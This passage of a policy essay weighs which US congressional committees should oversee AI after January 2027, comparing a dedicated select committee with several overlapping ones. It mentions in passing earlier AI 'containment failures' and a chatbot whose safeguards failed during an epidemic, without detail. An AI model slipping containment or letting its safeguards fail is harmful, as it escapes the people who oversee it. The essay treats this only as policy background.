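The overlap between the letters was also useful, because Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on outside investigators (TechSpot), matters that METR had agreed to leave out or could not examine fully. Greg Casar and dozens of other members requested the agents' logs in August, but Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained on 2 September that OpenAI had not released them. Casar's group had no subpoena power. Hawley will also lose his subcommittee when Democrats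 take over in January, so a new chair will decide whether to continue his inquiry.

### The contest before 3 January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January, and many of its future committee chairs have already said what they want to do about AI.

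Maggie Hassan, who will lead Senate Homeland Security, is probably the best prepared. She asked for the GAO's tests of whether chatbots would help plan attacks, and CBS News reports that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks. She has also advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety, according to a National Law Review (2026) survey of the coming investigations. These steps closely follow King's account, in which a committee builds expertise before claiming bills. The threats in the GAO's tests also fit easily under homeland security.

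Zoe Lofgren is in line to lead the House Science Committee. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* lists AI, quantum technology and fusion among her priorities. The committee has already approved a bill to write the government's AI standards body into law, which would make the weakest agency in the government's response to AI more secure. Approving the bill also strengthens the committee's claim to jurisdiction over model testing. Lofgren could exert influence through research and standards, but she would need other committees to make companies obey a standard.

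The most valuable power a committee could gain is writing binding rules for developers. In the House, Energy and Commerce has the best claim to it, and Frank Pallone will probably chair that committee. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte with Democratic cosponsors, would set uniform national requirements for testing and auditing models. Cosponsor Lori Trahan outlined changes on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains that her version would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, let states keep stronger laws, and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards.

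Putting the office in the Commerce Department also affects jurisdiction. If Congress passed the outline, the committees that oversee commerce would question the office's head every year, and after an epidemic involving a chatbot they would immediately ask what the office had known. If Trahan had put the same office in the Department of Homeland Security, Hassan's committee would have had a stronger claim. The senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, Maria Cantwell, published her own six principles for AI in October, including continuous testing and reports of serious failures, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

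The other committees have narrower claims. The Judiciary committees would handle criminal penalties and probably lawsuits against developers. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair House Armed Services, wants to bring back its investigations subcommittee and have defence officials testify more often in public. If he succeeds, the subcommittee could ask about the Minab strike and what Maven contributed to it.

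The Intelligence committees can see secret evidence that other committees cannot, but they can still be left out of an inquiry. In late November House Republicans excluded the Intelligence Committee from questioning Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about how advanced chips had reached China, but let Foreign Affairs and the select committee on China take part. Jim Himes, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, said its regular briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*).

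Members of several other committees also claimed the Nvidia affair. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists a letter to Trump that the senior Democrats on Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs, Judiciary and Oversight signed together, and demands for testimony before Senate Banking. The letter shows that committees can cooperate on a question when their leaders want the same answer, but all its signatories were in the minority and had no hearings or bills to compete over.

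#### How much the turf fights explain

*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that attributes the slow progress of AI legislation partly to disputes over jurisdiction. According to the article, four bills on advanced AI stalled in committee in the last two-year session, and the Republican chair of Energy and Commerce said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance.

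His headline probably overstates the role of turf fights. Legislators also disagree about whether tests should be mandatory and whether federal law should override state law, and Trump would have to sign any bill. A chair may block a bill because he dislikes it. There has been a good deal of opposition to creating a new committee before anyone has decided what laws it would favour, and that is better evidence of a turf fight.

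### One AI committee or several

Senators have proposed two versions of a dedicated committee. In September Ruben Gallego asked the Senate to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Ben Ray Luján supported the idea (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Gallego wants it to cover national security, jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and energy (Senator Gallego's office). Faisal says the committee could subpoena AI executives. John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in a letter on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers that would leave legislation to existing committees.

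Van Hollen lost the vote for Senate leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer had not said what he thought of a special committee. Reports about the House differ. Solender and Curi reported on 30 November that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, was creating a select committee on AI. A day later, Lau and colleagues wrote only that he had declined in October to rule one out, and cited a Semafor report that future chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. On 3 December Jeffries announced a coordinated effort against corruption (Hakeem Jeffries's office's *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force*, 2026), so he does not object to work that crosses committee lines.

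Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of Senate Commerce, said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". That is a fair objection to a committee with exclusive control over AI, since AI in hospitals and AI in missiles require different expertise. It does not apply to the proposals by Hickenlooper and Van Hollen, who both say the new committee would complement the existing ones.

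The strongest reason for a dedicated committee is that somebody would be responsible for asking about AI early. In the epidemic, its staff could ask developers in the first weeks to stop deleting conversations, while the health committees were dealing with vaccines. Staff who had worked on AI for a year would also know what to request. A general discussion is a poor substitute. Members of a House Oversight subcommittee raised chatbots in government offices, fake pornography, energy use and the war with Iran in a single meeting in April, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

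Several competing committees have a different advantage, because only one of them has to ask the right question. Suppose six committees each have a 30% chance of demanding the chat records in the first month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. But having more committees involved makes legislation harder to pass, because more people can block it. If a bill needs three chairs to agree, and each independently has a 60% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is 0.6³, or about 22%.

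These numbers are invented, and real committee chairs influence one another. In the House, the Speaker can also set deadlines for committees that delay. But the calculation shows why the same overlap can help an investigation and hurt a bill, and why a developer might prefer a single committee during an inquiry and several when Congress is about to regulate it.

#### Two earlier committees

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows the risk of concentrating power over a technology in one committee. It had expertise, access to secrets and the power to write laws, and it used them largely to promote atomic energy. An AI committee with the same powers could become too close to AI companies, which would be its main source of information and would have strong reasons to win over its members.

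A committee can also have too little power. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a House select committee on energy independence and global warming, led by Edward Markey. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". Markey's committee held dozens of hearings but could not write legislation. Markey was one of the two main authors of the climate bill the House passed in 2009, but the bill went through Energy and Commerce, where he also chaired a subcommittee. The bill failed in the Senate, and Republicans closed the select committee in 2011.

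For a hybrid catastrophe, Markey's model looks better than the atomic one, provided the committee can issue subpoenas. It would mainly establish what the AI system did, and could leave the resulting bills to the committees that know about laboratories, crime or commerce. Those bills would still have to get past several chairs. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) that the danger of AI systems automating AI research is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. That urgency supports a temporary committee with a deadline, like the one that assembled the homeland security bill, more than it supports a permanent one.

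A dedicated committee would also affect what people called the event. Its members would get more attention if the public thought of the epidemic as an AI disaster, and its staff would spend their time looking for AI's part in it, so they might exaggerate that part. After the ground stop of 13 November, such a committee could easily have called a hearing on the FAA's AI tool before anyone had traced the fault to a router. This risk is acceptable if other committees investigate at the same time and can contradict the dedicated committee, which is another reason not to give it sole control.

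How much of a committee's work is public would also matter. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise the nine private forums on AI that Schumer organised in 2023, where executives spoke to senators without reporters or the public present. In Schattschneider's terms, closed meetings keep bystanders out of the fight. A committee could not publish advice on growing a virus, but it could publicly question the developer about when the company found the conversations and why its safeguards failed.

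The House will settle much of this in the rules it adopts in January. The rules package can authorise select committees, and each standing committee then submits a plan for its oversight work (National Law Review, 2026). If the House decides against an AI committee, it can still create one after a catastrophe. But it took nine months to set up the select committee on homeland security in 2002, and during a similar delay a developer might delete the attackers' conversations.
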